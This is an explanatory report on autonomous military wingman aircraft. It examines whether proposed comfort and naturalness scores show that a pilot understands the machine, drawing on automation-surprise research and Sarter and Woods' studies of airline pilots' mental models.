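# Automation surprise and autonomous wingmen: do comfort and naturalness scores show that a pilot understands the machine?

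## What is an autonomous wingman, and what must a pilot understand about it?

An autonomous wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one. The pilot of the crewed aircraft gives it a high-level task, and software on board the wingman works out how to fly to carry out that task. One proposal is to judge these aircraft by how natural their motion is and how comfortable a pilot is near them. The question is whether a pilot who finds a wingman natural and comfortable also knows what it will do.

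Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with machines, found that experienced airline pilots who handled their automation well in routine flight still mispredicted it in unusual situations. The finding may not carry over to a wingman, which differs from an airliner's flight computer in many ways, but it gives a reason to doubt that a comfortable pilot understands the machine. Pilots become comfortable mostly in routine flight, because most flying is routine, yet they most need to know what the machine will do in unusual situations.

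### The aircraft and the pilot's job

The U.S. Air Force calls its autonomous wingmen collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs. They are meant to extend the reach, survivability and effectiveness of crewed aircraft (U.S. Air Force, *Test phase*, 2026). Two designs are in production, Anduril's FQ-44 Fury and General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance. Prototype designations start with a Y, as in YFQ-44A. European forces are developing their own wingmen (Rugamer and Plucinska, *As Europe rearms, 'wingman' aircraft take center stage*, 2026).

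A wingman of this kind differs from both a remote-controlled aircraft and an aircraft on autopilot. With remote control, a person on the ground moves the stick and the aircraft follows. Anduril called the YFQ-44A's first flight, in October 2025, semi-autonomous, meaning that no operator flew the aircraft with a stick and throttle, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. An autopilot follows a route that somebody planned beforehand. Shield AI (2026), the company that makes the Hivemind autonomy software, contrasts this with Hivemind, which it says can reroute around no-fly zones, avoid or engage obstacles and respond to unexpected conditions without human intervention.

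This leaves the pilot with three jobs. The first is to direct the wingman by ordering a result, such as a search of some area, while the software decides the route, height, speed and reaction to anything unforeseen. The second is to monitor the wingman by comparing what it does with what it should be doing. The third is to intervene when the two differ.

Monitoring a wingman depends on knowing what it should do next. Without that knowledge, a pilot can watch closely and still miss the moment when it goes wrong, or may intervene when it is behaving correctly. The flexibility that Shield AI advertises makes monitoring harder, because the pilot has to recognise detours that he or she did not order. That flexibility also makes the wingman useful, since there would be little point in leaving the flying to software if the pilot had to approve every turn.

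### Flight tests up to December 2026

Crewed fighters first flew alongside the YFQ-44A and the YFQ-42A in the summer of 2026, but their pilots did not control the drones. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a test in early October in which the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat fighter, issued "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A". *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) adds that the drone's software interpreted the directives and executed them in real time, flying manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force plans to use the data for software integration, developmental testing and further CCA concepts. These planned uses do not include assessing how well the F-22 pilot could predict the drone's next move.

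On 26 October, two FQ-44As running Hivemind flew in formation over the Nevada Test and Training Range and performed coordinated air-combat manoeuvres, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, calls it the first "multi-ship" formation of CCAs and says they practised tactics against enemy aircraft too distant to see. According to the automatically generated summary at the top of the Greek article, an operator on the ground gave the two aircraft general instructions and did not need to guide them continuously. If that is right, neither October test had one airborne pilot controlling several of these wingmen, which is the arrangement the Air Force is working towards.

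The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and an eventual fleet of 1,000, and it expects the first to enter service around the end of the decade. It has not decided how many one person will direct. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes that past proposals ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter.

The same article reports a warning from Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, who spoke at a training and simulation conference on 1 December. Cropsey said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming military operators in general. "I think we risk drowning people in the data", Cropsey said of what happens once the drones and all the other sensors share their data. Cropsey proposed making the systems simple for the user. Anyone can use a phone, even though it is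 enormously complex inside, and Cropsey thought decisions in a fight that includes CCAs should be about as intuitive.

That analogy is ambiguous, because an interface can be simple while the behaviour behind it is hard to predict. A pilot might order a search with one tap on a cockpit touchscreen tablet (the main candidate so far for the controls) and have no idea how the wingman will behave if it loses its radio link halfway through. Whether a simpler display helps depends on what its designers remove. Removing clutter leaves the pilot more attention for the wingman, but removing the line that shows the wingman's current task takes away information the pilot needs to predict what it will do.

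### Modes, mental models and surprises

Research on automation has a small vocabulary for these problems, and an ordinary car is enough to explain it.

Suppose a driver on a motorway sets adaptive cruise control to 110 kilometres per hour. The car holds that speed on an open road, but when it comes up behind a lorry doing 80, it slows down and keeps a fixed gap. Holding a speed and holding a gap are two *modes*. A mode is a setting that determines an automated system's goal and how it responds to inputs.

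The driver follows the lorry for twenty minutes, then turns off onto a curving exit ramp while the lorry carries on along the motorway. The sensor now detects clear road ahead, and the car accelerates towards 110 in the middle of the bend, although the driver has pressed nothing. Engineers call this an *indirect mode change*, a change of mode that the automation makes without an immediately preceding instruction to do so. For the driver it is an *automation surprise*, an event in which automation does something its user did not expect, or fails to do what the user expected. The cruise control has no fault and has worked as its designers intended.

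The driver's *mental model*, the working idea of how a system behaves that a person uses to predict it, failed. This driver's model was something like "the car goes as fast as the one in front", which is wrong but gave correct predictions for twenty minutes. The driver also lacked *mode awareness*, which means knowing what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Its absence is called *mode confusion*. If asked a minute before the exit, the driver would have accurately described the drive as smooth and comfortable.

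The last term, *calibration*, is the match between how confident a person is and how often that person is right. Say the driver makes twenty forecasts about the car and is 90 per cent sure of each. If eighteen come true, the driver is well calibrated. If only twelve do, the driver is right 60 per cent of the time and overconfident by 30 percentage points. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. A driver who is 50 per cent sure and right half the time knows little about the car but is aware of this, and will probably keep a foot near the brake.

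### Three questions about a machine

Pilots of automated airliners have long asked three questions about their equipment: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? In this report, a pilot *understands* a wingman if they can answer all three correctly.

The questions come apart in practice. Imagine that a pilot has sent a wingman to search an area to the east, and it turns north. It may be going around a no-fly zone, in which case it will swing back east in a minute. Or it has detected another aircraft and is manoeuvring to get a better look. Or it has lost its radio link and is flying home. A pilot looking out of the window can say "it is turning north" in every case, but that describes only the motion. The goal behind the motion decides what happens next, and the turn could be equally smooth and equally natural in all three cases. (Some motion does give away its goal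 early. Researchers call that property legibility, and it is one of the better reasons to hope that natural motion helps.)

Of the three questions, "what will it do next?" is the easiest to check, since the pilot commits to an answer and the wingman's next action shows whether it was right. Testing that question alone is not enough, because a pilot with a wrong model of the wingman can predict correctly for a long time, as the driver did behind the lorry. "Why did it do that?" tests whether the pilot understands the reasons for the wingman's behaviour, and a pilot who does can use them to make a prediction in a new situation.

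A sensible standard is that the pilot can predict any wingman behaviour that would change the pilot's own next decision, such as crossing in front of the pilot's aircraft or abandoning its task. Exactly how the wingman trims its speed in the cruise hardly matters. The pilot does not need to know how the software works internally. Pilots already fly with human wingmen without knowing their thoughts, relying on common training and agreed tactics.

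A pilot needs to be able to predict what the wingman will do, especially when the two aircraft fly close together or when the pilot's own plan depends on the wingman being in a certain place at a certain time. Prediction may matter less when the wingman is far away on a separate task, reliably does its job and keeps out of the way. But the pilot must still intervene if it stops working reliably.

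A wingman also poses a difficulty that a human colleague does not, because its decision-making can change while the aircraft looks exactly the same. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) describes a flight on which one drone switched in mid-air from one company's autonomy software to another's and completed test tasks with both. When Shield AI won the production contract for the CCA programme's autonomy software in June, it pointed out that the Air Force can upgrade the software independently of the aircraft (Shield AI, 2026). Separate upgrades may fix bad behaviour quickly, but they also mean that a mental model a pilot built up over fifty flights may be out of date on the fifty-first.

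### Comfort, trust, acceptance and workload

Understanding is one of several things a wingman programme might want to measure in its pilots. The others are easy to confuse with it, partly because they tend to improve together in a good team.

| Quantity | What it means for a wingman | What a programme could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The pilot can say correctly what the wingman is doing, what it will do next and why | Choosing what to train and what the display must show |
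| Comfort | The pilot feels at ease with the wingman nearby | Setting how closely and how abruptly it may fly |
| Trust | The pilot is willing to rely on it when a failure would be costly | Finding pilots who delegate too little, or check too little |
| Acceptance | The pilot is willing to take it on missions | Judging whether squadrons will use the aircraft they receive |
| Workload | The wingman takes up a certain share of the pilot's attention and time | Deciding how many wingmen one pilot can direct |

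Comfort has practical value even if it doesn't show understanding, because a pilot who is uneasy about a drone off the wingtip will watch the drone instead of the battle. Calls for the Air Force to build trust in drone wingmen date back to at least 2022 (Losey, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). But more trust is an improvement only up to the level the machine warrants. A pilot who trusts a wingman beyond that level will stop checking it, and checking is how the pilot would discover that the trust was misplaced.

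Workload scores can mislead in a similar way. A low score may mean either that the pilot understands the wingman well enough to check it at a glance or that the pilot has stopped keeping track of it. Acceptance is an even weaker sign of understanding, since a pilot can welcome a wingman just because it carries extra missiles.

A pilot's lasting comfort with a wingman suggests that the pilot's expectations are coming true, but only in situations the pilot has already met, and only if the pilot notices any surprises. People are often uneasy around things they cannot predict, so a pilot who kept noticing surprises would presumably stop feeling comfortable. But suppose the pilot expects the wingman to turn back at the edge of the search area, looks away, and never learns that it flew on for another minute. The pilot has mispredicted the wingman and will still honestly report a comfortable flight.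 To catch the error, someone would have had to ask the pilot for a prediction beforehand and compare it with the recorded flight path.

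## What do comfort and naturalness scores for a wingman measure?

The proposal to judge wingmen by naturalness and comfort comes from *Loyal Wingman Assessment* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2024), a two-page conference paper from Brazil. ("Loyal wingman" is another name for an autonomous wingman.) Dantas and colleagues want wingmen to fit smoothly into formations with human pilots, and they define five measures of how well a wingman does this. A computer calculates all five from the recorded flight paths of the wingman and the pilot's aircraft.

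| Score | Meant to capture | What the computer works out |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Naturalness | The average of the wingman's squared velocity |
| M2 | Naturalness | The average of its squared acceleration |
| M3 | Naturalness | The average of its squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) |
| M4 | Comfort | The smallest distance between the two aircraft during the flight |
| M5 | Comfort | The number of moments when they were too close or closing too fast |

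These are *computed scores*. A *rating* is a pilot's answer on a questionnaire about, say, how comfortable the flight was. A distance in nautical miles and a mark on a five-point scale can therefore both be called "comfort". None of the five computed scores uses the task the pilot ordered, the wingman's current mode or anything the pilot expects.

### Definitions from robots that move among people

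The ideas of comfort and naturalness come from research on robots in places like museums, homes and shopping malls. Kruse, Pandey and colleagues surveyed that research in *Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2013). They found that researchers used words like "comfort" and "natural" loosely, so they proposed three definitions. Comfort means that people feel neither annoyed nor stressed when they deal with a robot. Naturalness is how closely the robot's low-level behaviour, such as its speed and smoothness, resembles a human's. Sociability means that the robot follows explicit cultural conventions, such as walking on the right in a corridor.

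By these definitions, comfort is a feeling, and Kruse and colleagues separate it from safety. In one experiment they describe, a robot drove towards people at 4.5 metres per second and stopped safely half a metre away, but the people still felt unsafe. Motion that feels safe to an observer can also end in a collision.

Naturalness is more closely linked to understanding. People who watch a moving robot try to work out its goal and next move, and researchers hoped that humanlike motion would make this easier. But Kruse and colleagues present this benefit as an assumption. They also warn that a humanlike robot may give observers false ideas about what it can do, although they saw no sign that this had yet caused problems in navigation.

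They separate sociability from the other two with an example about a queue. A robot could move smoothly from its place in a queue to the front while keeping a polite distance from everyone. Its motion would be natural and it would respect people's personal space, but it would have broken the rule that matters to the people waiting. Dantas and colleagues kept comfort and naturalness for their wingman and left out sociability. In the air, the closest equivalent to the rules of a queue is agreed tactics. A wingman could break them by flying smoothly, at a polite distance from the pilot, into the airspace where the pilot was about to fire a missile.

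The formulas come from a more recent paper, *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which turned the three definitions into numbers for robots in crowds. It measures comfort by the share of time a robot spends within 1.2 metres of somebody and the share of time its projected path crosses a person's. It measures naturalness by average squared jerk and the share of time the robot moves faster than 1.5 metres per second, roughly the top of normal walking speed. Its sociability score is based on the side on which the robot passes people. The wingman's jerk score is the same as the paper's, and its comfort scores adapt the idea of personal space to aircraft.

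### The three naturalness scores

All three naturalness scores share one formula:

$$M_n = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\bigl[p^{(n)}(t)\bigr]^2, \qquad n = 1, 2, 3$$

Here *p(t)* is the wingman's position at time *t*, *T* is the length of the flight, and the raised *(n)* means taking the rate of change *n* times, which gives velocity for *n* = 1, acceleration for *n* = 2 and jerk for *n* = 3. The computer squares this quantity at each moment and averages the squares over the flight. Squaring stops positive and negative values from cancelling and gives large values extra weight.

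The next step is to compare the averages with thresholds that approximate the levels of human pilots in that type of aircraft. Dantas and colleagues give no values for these thresholds. Until somebody measures them, we can use the scores to rank two wingmen but not to tell whether either one flies like a human.

The meaning of the scores also depends on whether a threshold is a maximum or a target. People tend to walk with close to the minimum possible jerk, so low jerk counts as humanlike in a corridor, but fighter pilots in combat turn hard. A wingman that flew straight at constant speed through a dogfight would stay under any maximum, because its acceleration and jerk would both be zero, but pilots wouldn't find that natural. The scores make more sense if the wingman's averages have to be close to those of a human pilot on the same kind of mission.

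Dantas and colleagues intend the velocity score to highlight variations in speed from human norms, but it averages squared velocity, so it mostly measures how fast the aircraft flies. A wingman that spends half the flight at 300 knots and half at 500 scores 170,000 knots squared, about the same as one that flies at a steady 412 knots. Wang and colleagues used a version that at least measures departures from a human norm, the share of time above a human limit.

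The jerk score averages squared jerk over the whole flight, so a single jolt can score about the same as constant slight trembling. Suppose a wingman flies for ten minutes with no jerk except for one second at 50 metres per second cubed. Its average squared jerk is 2,500 divided by 600, or about 4.2. A second wingman that trembles slightly for the entire ten minutes, at 2 metres per second cubed, scores 4.0. A pilot would probably remember the jolt but might not notice the trembling.

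A programme could fix these flaws by measuring how much speed varies, reporting the worst jolt alongside the average and collecting thresholds from human flights. The scores would then describe the wingman's motion better, but they would still measure only that motion.

### The two comfort scores

The minimum-distance score, M4, is the simplest of the five. It is the smallest distance between the two aircraft at any moment in the recording. A larger minimum counts as more comfortable.

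The distance depends on both aircraft, so a nervous pilot who steers away from the wingman can increase the minimum distance and raise the comfort score. The same half-mile may also be less comfortable on a pilot's first flight than on the fiftieth. Kruse and colleagues cite a study in which people accepted shorter distances to a robot over a period of weeks.

The collision-risk score, M5, is the number of moments in the recording when the aircraft are closer than a critical distance or are closing so fast that they could meet within a critical time. Dantas and colleagues recommend a critical distance of 0.5 nautical miles (about 930 metres) for first trials, but they don't give a value for the critical time. The time to meet is the distance divided by the closing speed, so aircraft 1 nautical mile apart and closing at 200 knots could meet in 18 seconds. That moment would count if the critical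 time were 30 seconds, but not if it were 15 seconds.

The algorithm as printed has a sign error. It calculates closing speed as

$$v_{\text{close}} = \frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{d}$$

where **r** is the pilot's position minus the wingman's, **v** is the pilot's velocity minus the wingman's, and *d* is the distance between them. This is the rate at which the distance *grows*. It is positive when the aircraft separate, but the algorithm treats a positive value as a sign that they are converging.

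For example, if the pilot flies at 300 knots, 1 nautical mile ahead of a wingman flying in the same direction at 500 knots, the wingman is catching up at 200 knots. The formula gives −200, which the algorithm treats as an increasing distance, so it doesn't count a collision risk. If the speeds are swapped, the wingman drops back at 200 knots and the formula gives +200. The time to reach is then 18 seconds, and with a critical time of 30 seconds the algorithm counts a collision risk even though the aircraft are flying apart. The velocity term is correct, and a minus sign in front of the formula fixes the error.

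Dantas and colleagues base the score on the time to the closest point of approach, the moment when two aircraft pass each other most closely. Even with the right sign, dividing distance by closing speed gives that time only if the aircraft are heading straight for each other. Suppose the wingman is 1 nautical mile away, moves at 200 knots relative to the pilot, and is on course to pass 0.6 nautical miles to one side. The closing speed is then 160 knots and the time to reach is 22.5 seconds, but the closest approach comes after 14.4 seconds, and the wingman never gets inside the half-mile limit. With a critical time of 30 seconds, the score would still count a risk. That may be sensible for a warning system, where a false alarm does less harm than failing to warn of a collision, but it makes the count harder to interpret as a measure of comfort.

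Formation flying is a bigger problem, because military aircraft in formation are often much less than half a nautical mile apart. A wingman that held its assigned place 0.2 nautical miles from the pilot for ten minutes would be doing what the pilot wanted, but it would be counted 600 times if the recorder saved one position per second and 6,000 times if it saved ten. Dividing by the number of recorded moments, as Wang and colleagues did with their personal-space score, would remove the effect of the recording rate, but the half-mile limit would still need to change with the formation.

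### The pilot study that Dantas and colleagues proposed

Dantas and colleagues proposed a study to test the scores against pilots' opinions. Military pilots with varied experience would fly a combat air patrol alongside a wingman in ASA, a combat simulator developed in Brazil, to defend a point of interest. After each trial, the pilots would fill in a questionnaire on naturalness and comfort, and the researchers would correlate the answers with the computed scores. A separate index would measure how well the human and the wingman had defended the point together.

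Such a study would be worth doing. If the computed scores correlated strongly with the pilots' ratings, engineers could test thousands of simulated flights for comfort without asking a pilot about each one. If they didn't, engineers would know not to tune a wingman to those scores. But the study would only compare two measures of comfort. It wouldn't ask pilots to predict what the wingman is about to do and check their answers, so neither a high nor a low correlation would show whether they understood it.

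The study does not seem to have taken place. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026), a November 2026 summary of Dantas's doctoral thesis, mentions the wingman paper only in passing and reports no test of the five scores with pilots. The equipment is available, since a module from 2025 lets pilots fly in the simulator's scenarios.

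The same summary describes a different use of pilots' judgement. The researchers trained simulated fighters to cooperate, using a reward based on the team's advantage in angle and speed, then showed recordings to Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots. The pilots recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. This is encouraging about the software's behaviour, but recognising a manoeuvre in a recording is easier than predicting it in the air, because the viewer sees how it ends.

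Two other studies suggest how computed scores might compare with ratings. The one closer to the wingman case is *SoRTS* (Navarro, Patrikar and colleagues, including Dantas, 2023). The researchers asked 26 certified pilots to land in a flight simulator while a second aircraft tried to land on the same runway. The second aircraft was flown by a human, by a planning algorithm also called SoRTS, or by a simpler version of the algorithm that chose only one step at a time. Each pilot flew with all three and rated them on five-point scales.

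The pilots rated the simpler version worse than both the human and the full algorithm on a measure that averaged comfort and predictability, and both differences were statistically significant. Navarro and colleagues also computed how long the aircraft spent within 0.3 kilometres of each other, a measure similar to the wingman's comfort scores. This time did not differ significantly between any two of the three partners. With only 26 pilots and few close encounters, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the pilots had noticed something about the simpler version that the separation score did not reflect, such as its tendency to cut corners on the way to the runway.

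In that study, comfort correlated with trust at 0.92, and predictability correlated with trust at 0.77. Both correlations are strong, but the predictability rating was the pilots' opinion of how predictable the other aircraft had been. Navarro and colleagues did not ask them to make predictions. They also averaged the predictability and comfort ratings into one score, which can't distinguish a pilot who felt comfortable with an unpredictable partner from one who felt uneasy with a predictable one.

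For ground robots, the evidence supports measures of distance more than measures of smoothness. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 runs of a wheeled robot among people, showed them as top-down animations to 70 raters, and compared the ratings with eleven computed scores. The robot's distance from the nearest person correlated with how unobtrusive and friendly the raters found it. Smoothness was much harder to capture. The researchers had expected the robot's total change of heading to reflect it, but only the time the robot took to reach its goal correlated well enough with rated smoothness.

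This matters for the wingman because smoothness is a large part of what "naturalness" means. *Loyal Wingman Assessment* defines naturalness as half smoothness and half likeness to human motion, and *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for service robots, defines it only as the smoothness of the robot's path. Trepella and colleagues did not test average squared jerk, so the wingman's jerk score might do better than the scores they tried. Their raters also watched animations of a slow robot instead of sharing a room or flying in formation with it.

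Trepella and colleagues' attempt to combine scores shows the risk of choosing a formula after seeing the ratings. They used the computed scores to sort the 24 runs into two groups and checked whether the raters' answers produced the same groups. With all eleven scores, agreement was no better than chance. The best subset did much better, reaching 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But they tried all 2,047 possible combinations on only 24 runs, so some were likely to look good by luck. A wingman programme that tuned its scores to a few simulator flights would run the same risk.

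### Two wingmen with identical scores

Even if somebody repaired the formulas, ran the pilot study and found that the computed scores matched the ratings perfectly, a pilot could still have wrong expectations about a wingman with excellent scores.

Suppose two wingmen, A and B, have software that differs only in the rule for what to do if the datalink, the radio connection to the pilot's aircraft, fails. A holds formation, while B waits 30 seconds and then turns for home. A pilot flies one patrol with each. The wingmen follow identical paths, the pilot flies the same way on both patrols, and the link never fails.

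A and B get the same five scores because the computer calculates them from the same positions. A pilot who believes that a wingman holds formation after losing its link would be right about A and wrong about B. If the link failed on the patrol with B, the pilot would be counting on a wingman that was no longer alongside. If both aircraft were flying directly away from home at 400 knots, B would be about 27 nautical miles away two minutes after the failure, ignoring the time it takes to turn back.

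So no score computed from those recorded paths alone can show whether the pilot is right or wrong, because the paths are the same in both cases and any formula gives the same output for the same input. Better thresholds would not help, and neither would a neural network trained on a million flights, if the paths were its only input.

The example also works with one wingman and two pilots. Both pilots fly the same patrol with B in the same way, but one has read about the 30-second rule and the other assumes that B will stay. Their scores are again identical, even though only one of them knows B's rule.

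A pilot who holds the same belief about wingmen A and B, and has had the same experience with both, has no reason to rate them differently. Questions about what happens when the link fails could pick up a difference, but they would test the pilot's knowledge instead of recording comfort.

No two real wingmen fly exactly the same path, and the example assumes they do only to simplify the proof. The same problem arises in practice because a wingman normally has rules for situations that a given flight never reaches. The simulated fighters in the thesis summary choose their actions with a behaviour tree, a branching set of rules with separate branches for formation flight, patrol, collision avoidance, reactions to threats and return to base. On a quiet patrol, some of those branches never run, so the recorded path contains no information about how the wingman would react to a threat.

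A recording of a flight on which the link fails would show the difference between A and B, but B might not score worse for it. Suppose the wingman starts 0.3 nautical miles from the pilot. A holds formation and, even with the sign corrected, is counted as a collision risk at every recorded moment. B turns smoothly away and is no longer counted once it is more than half a mile from the pilot. B's turn adds some acceleration and jerk, though perhaps no more than a human pilot's would. B then scores at least as well as A on comfort, even though it surprised the pilot.

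Comfort and naturalness scores could still correlate with understanding in practice. Teams that work hard on smooth motion may also work hard to give their wingmen rules that pilots expect, and an air force could train every pilot on the lost-link rule before the first flight. Natural motion might also help pilots see what a wingman is trying to do. If pilots with high-scoring wingmen knew the lost-link rule 80 per cent of the time, and pilots with low-scoring ones 50 per cent, a high score would be evidence that a pilot knew the rule, even though one in five of those pilots would not know it. The real percentages could also be equal or reversed, and finding out would require a separate measure of what the pilots know, in addition to the five scores.

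## What did Sarter and Woods find when they tested pilots on their automation?

Sarter and Woods built a separate measure of that kind for airline pilots in the early 1990s. They collected pilots' accounts of automation surprises, turned the recurring problems into events on a simulated flight, and compared what pilots expected the automation to do with what it would do. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) covers both the survey and the experiment, which also appeared in journals in 1992 and 1994 respectively.

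The automation was the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can steer an airliner along a planned route and control its height and speed. Pilots can type in a whole flight path as a series of targets, using a keyboard with a small screen, and the system follows it without further input. They can also use a panel of knobs and buttons to dial in a single heading, height or speed and select the mode that will capture and hold it. Abbreviations on each pilot's main flight display show which modes are active. The system also changes modes indirectly. For example, it switches from climbing to holding height when the aircraft reaches its target height, and it abandons an ordered climb rate that is too steep to maintain a safe speed.

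### Surprises that pilots reported

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. The respondents averaged 944 hours on the type and about 7,700 hours of flying in total, so most were well past the beginner stage. Sarter and Woods asked them to agree or disagree with two statements about the automation, and to describe in detail surprises they had experienced and modes they did not understand.

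The largest group, 63 reports, concerned vertical navigation, in which the system plans and flies climbs and descents. In 25 of these, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what it did to stay on that path.

One crew described how a small omission led to a steep, fast descent. Air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did, but they never changed the cruise height in the computer, and the aircraft flew level past the point where it should have begun to descend. Its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots had worked out the cause and started the descent themselves, the aircraft was well above its planned path. To get back to that path, the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute, which caused an alert at air traffic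 control and took the aircraft up to its maximum speed.

Another 54 reports concerned data entry. The airline used three slightly different versions of the system's software, which required different formats and procedures for some entries. A pilot who typed a new height restriction in the wrong format got an "Invalid Entry" message that did not help them find the correct format. This often happened under time pressure, and in some cases it contributed to the aircraft breaking a height restriction.

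Indirect mode changes accounted for 28 reports. Most often, a pilot had set a rate of climb or descent, the speed had drifted out of its permitted range, and the system had switched to a mode that protects the speed. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically even though nobody had touched the controls.

Smaller groups of reports described other wrong expectations. Some pilots, for example, had lowered the cruise speed during the flight and assumed that the computer would also use the new speed for the descent. It kept the old descent speed, so the aircraft sped up when they expected it to slow down.

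These counts include only the surprises that pilots noticed, remembered and were willing to describe. They don't measure how common each problem was, because only 15 per cent of the pilots replied and one pilot could send in several reports.

### Ten crews in training

Sarter also watched ten crews of experienced pilots who were learning to fly the 737-300. She attended fifteen three-hour simulator sessions and noted how the crews operated the system and where they had trouble. She also listened to their discussions with the instructor, which helped show whether a pilot could explain why an instruction worked or was just following a recipe.

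The crews learned the basics quickly. Almost all their trouble with entering data or finding the right page came in the first three of the six kinds of session she observed. In the later sessions, which included system failures, the pilots' errors and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together.

Some pilots knew facts about the automation but could not use them. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle, which moves the engine levers, does during takeoff and climb, but struggle to work out what it would do if the crew had to abandon the takeoff. Psychologists call this *inert knowledge*. It makes understanding hard to test, because a pilot can pass a written exam on the autothrottle and still not use that knowledge when it is needed.

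The training also left some gaps in pilots' knowledge. Six of the ten crews paired a pilot who had already flown a highly automated aircraft with one who had not. The newcomer sometimes held back questions for fear of slowing the other pilot down.

### How the reported problems became test events

Sarter and Woods wanted every pilot in the experiment to face the situations that had caused trouble. A simulated flight could be realistic and still include none of them, so they worked with a flight instructor to choose tasks and events that would bring out the problems they had found. They fitted these into one flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco.

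| Problem in the survey | Reports | Event or question on the simulated flight |
|---|---|---|
| The system changed mode without an instruction | 28 | During a climb, pilots had to say what the system would do if the ordered climb rate was too high |
| Pilots lost track of which target the system was using | 10 | The instructor set a thrust marker to a different value from the computer's, and pilots had to say which one the autothrottle would follow |
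| There were too many ways to do one task | 10 | Pilots chose a method and then had to name the alternatives |
| New data did not carry over to related pages | 9 | Pilots entered new cruise values and had to say whether the descent would use them |
| The approach mode would not disengage | 6 | With the aircraft locked on to its landing path, pilots had to say how they would leave that mode to avoid traffic |
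| The effects of a partial failure were unclear | 3 | The signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed |

Many of these are *prediction probes*, questions or staged events that make a person commit to a forecast of the machine's behaviour, which somebody then checks. Sarter and Woods added another kind whenever the aircraft was about to change what it was doing, for instance by levelling off. They asked the pilot which mode abbreviations the display would show during the change.

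Twenty pilots took part. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300 and had flown highly automated aircraft for an average of 1,011 hours. The other six were about to finish their training on that aircraft and had never flown a highly automated airliner in service. All volunteered and received a small payment.

Each pilot flew the hour-long flight in a training simulator that had the relevant cockpit instruments but did not move. An instructor sat in the other seat and played both the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer sat behind them and recorded the pilot's actions on a sheet that listed the ways each event might unfold. The researchers asked most of their questions at quiet moments, without stopping the simulation. Some events happened during the flight, but for others, such as an aborted takeoff, the pilots only had to say what they would do.

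### What the twenty pilots knew

The pilots were good at routine tasks, so an examiner who tested only those would have had little reason to worry. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with tasks such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern, setting up an approach or entering height restrictions.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Early in the takeoff run, the autothrottle pushes the engine levers forward to takeoff thrust. It stops driving them at 64 knots, and from then on they stay wherever the pilot puts them. If a pilot aborting at 40 knots pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again and the engines return to takeoff thrust.

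Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the levers back, use reverse thrust and brake, but did not mention the autothrottle. When the researchers asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three realised they had left something out. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Sarter and Woods doubted that these two would do so, since a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move has little reason to hold them.

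The remaining four pilots disconnected the autothrottle at once, but only three could explain why. The fourth believed it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. That pilot would have stopped the aircraft as well as the others, so correct behaviour did not prove understanding here. A good procedure can make up for a gap in a pilot's mental model, but only in situations the procedure covers.

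The pilots did little better when they had to predict what the display would show during takeoff. The two most important abbreviations show that the autothrottle is driving the engines to takeoff thrust and, later, that it has stopped driving the levers. Five of the 20 pilots expected both, twelve expected only one and three expected neither. Only one pilot could predict the entire sequence of indications.

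Pilots can take off safely without reciting the abbreviations, but they need to know what the abbreviations mean because these show whether the autothrottle or the pilot controls the levers. A pilot who doesn't know what should appear is unlikely to notice when it is missing. The aborted-takeoff question tested much the same knowledge through an action, and about as few pilots got it right.

Another question did depend partly on memory. The go-around mode, which flies the aircraft away from an abandoned landing, becomes available when the aircraft descends below 2,000 feet. Five pilots knew this, and eight more knew that it depended on height but could not remember the number. Three thought that the mode became available when the aircraft locked on to its descent path, and four did not know. The eight who could not remember the number had a roughly correct mental model, so it seems harsh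 to count them with the three who named the wrong condition.

The question about approach mode revealed more serious gaps. In this mode, the aircraft follows one radio beam, the localizer, to stay in line with the runway and another, the glideslope, to guide its descent. Once the system has locked on to both, the pilot can leave the mode in three ways: by pressing the go-around buttons, switching off the autopilot and both flight directors (the steering guides on the displays), or retuning a navigation radio. Three pilots knew all three ways, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven named at least one way that works and at least one that doesn't, such as pressing the approach button again.

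If air traffic control orders a turn to avoid a collision, a pilot has no time to try out buttons. One crew in the survey faced a similar situation when a controller told them to stop descending and turn 90 degrees left to make room for other traffic. They selected two other modes, but neither engaged, and they ended up turning off all the automatic flight systems.

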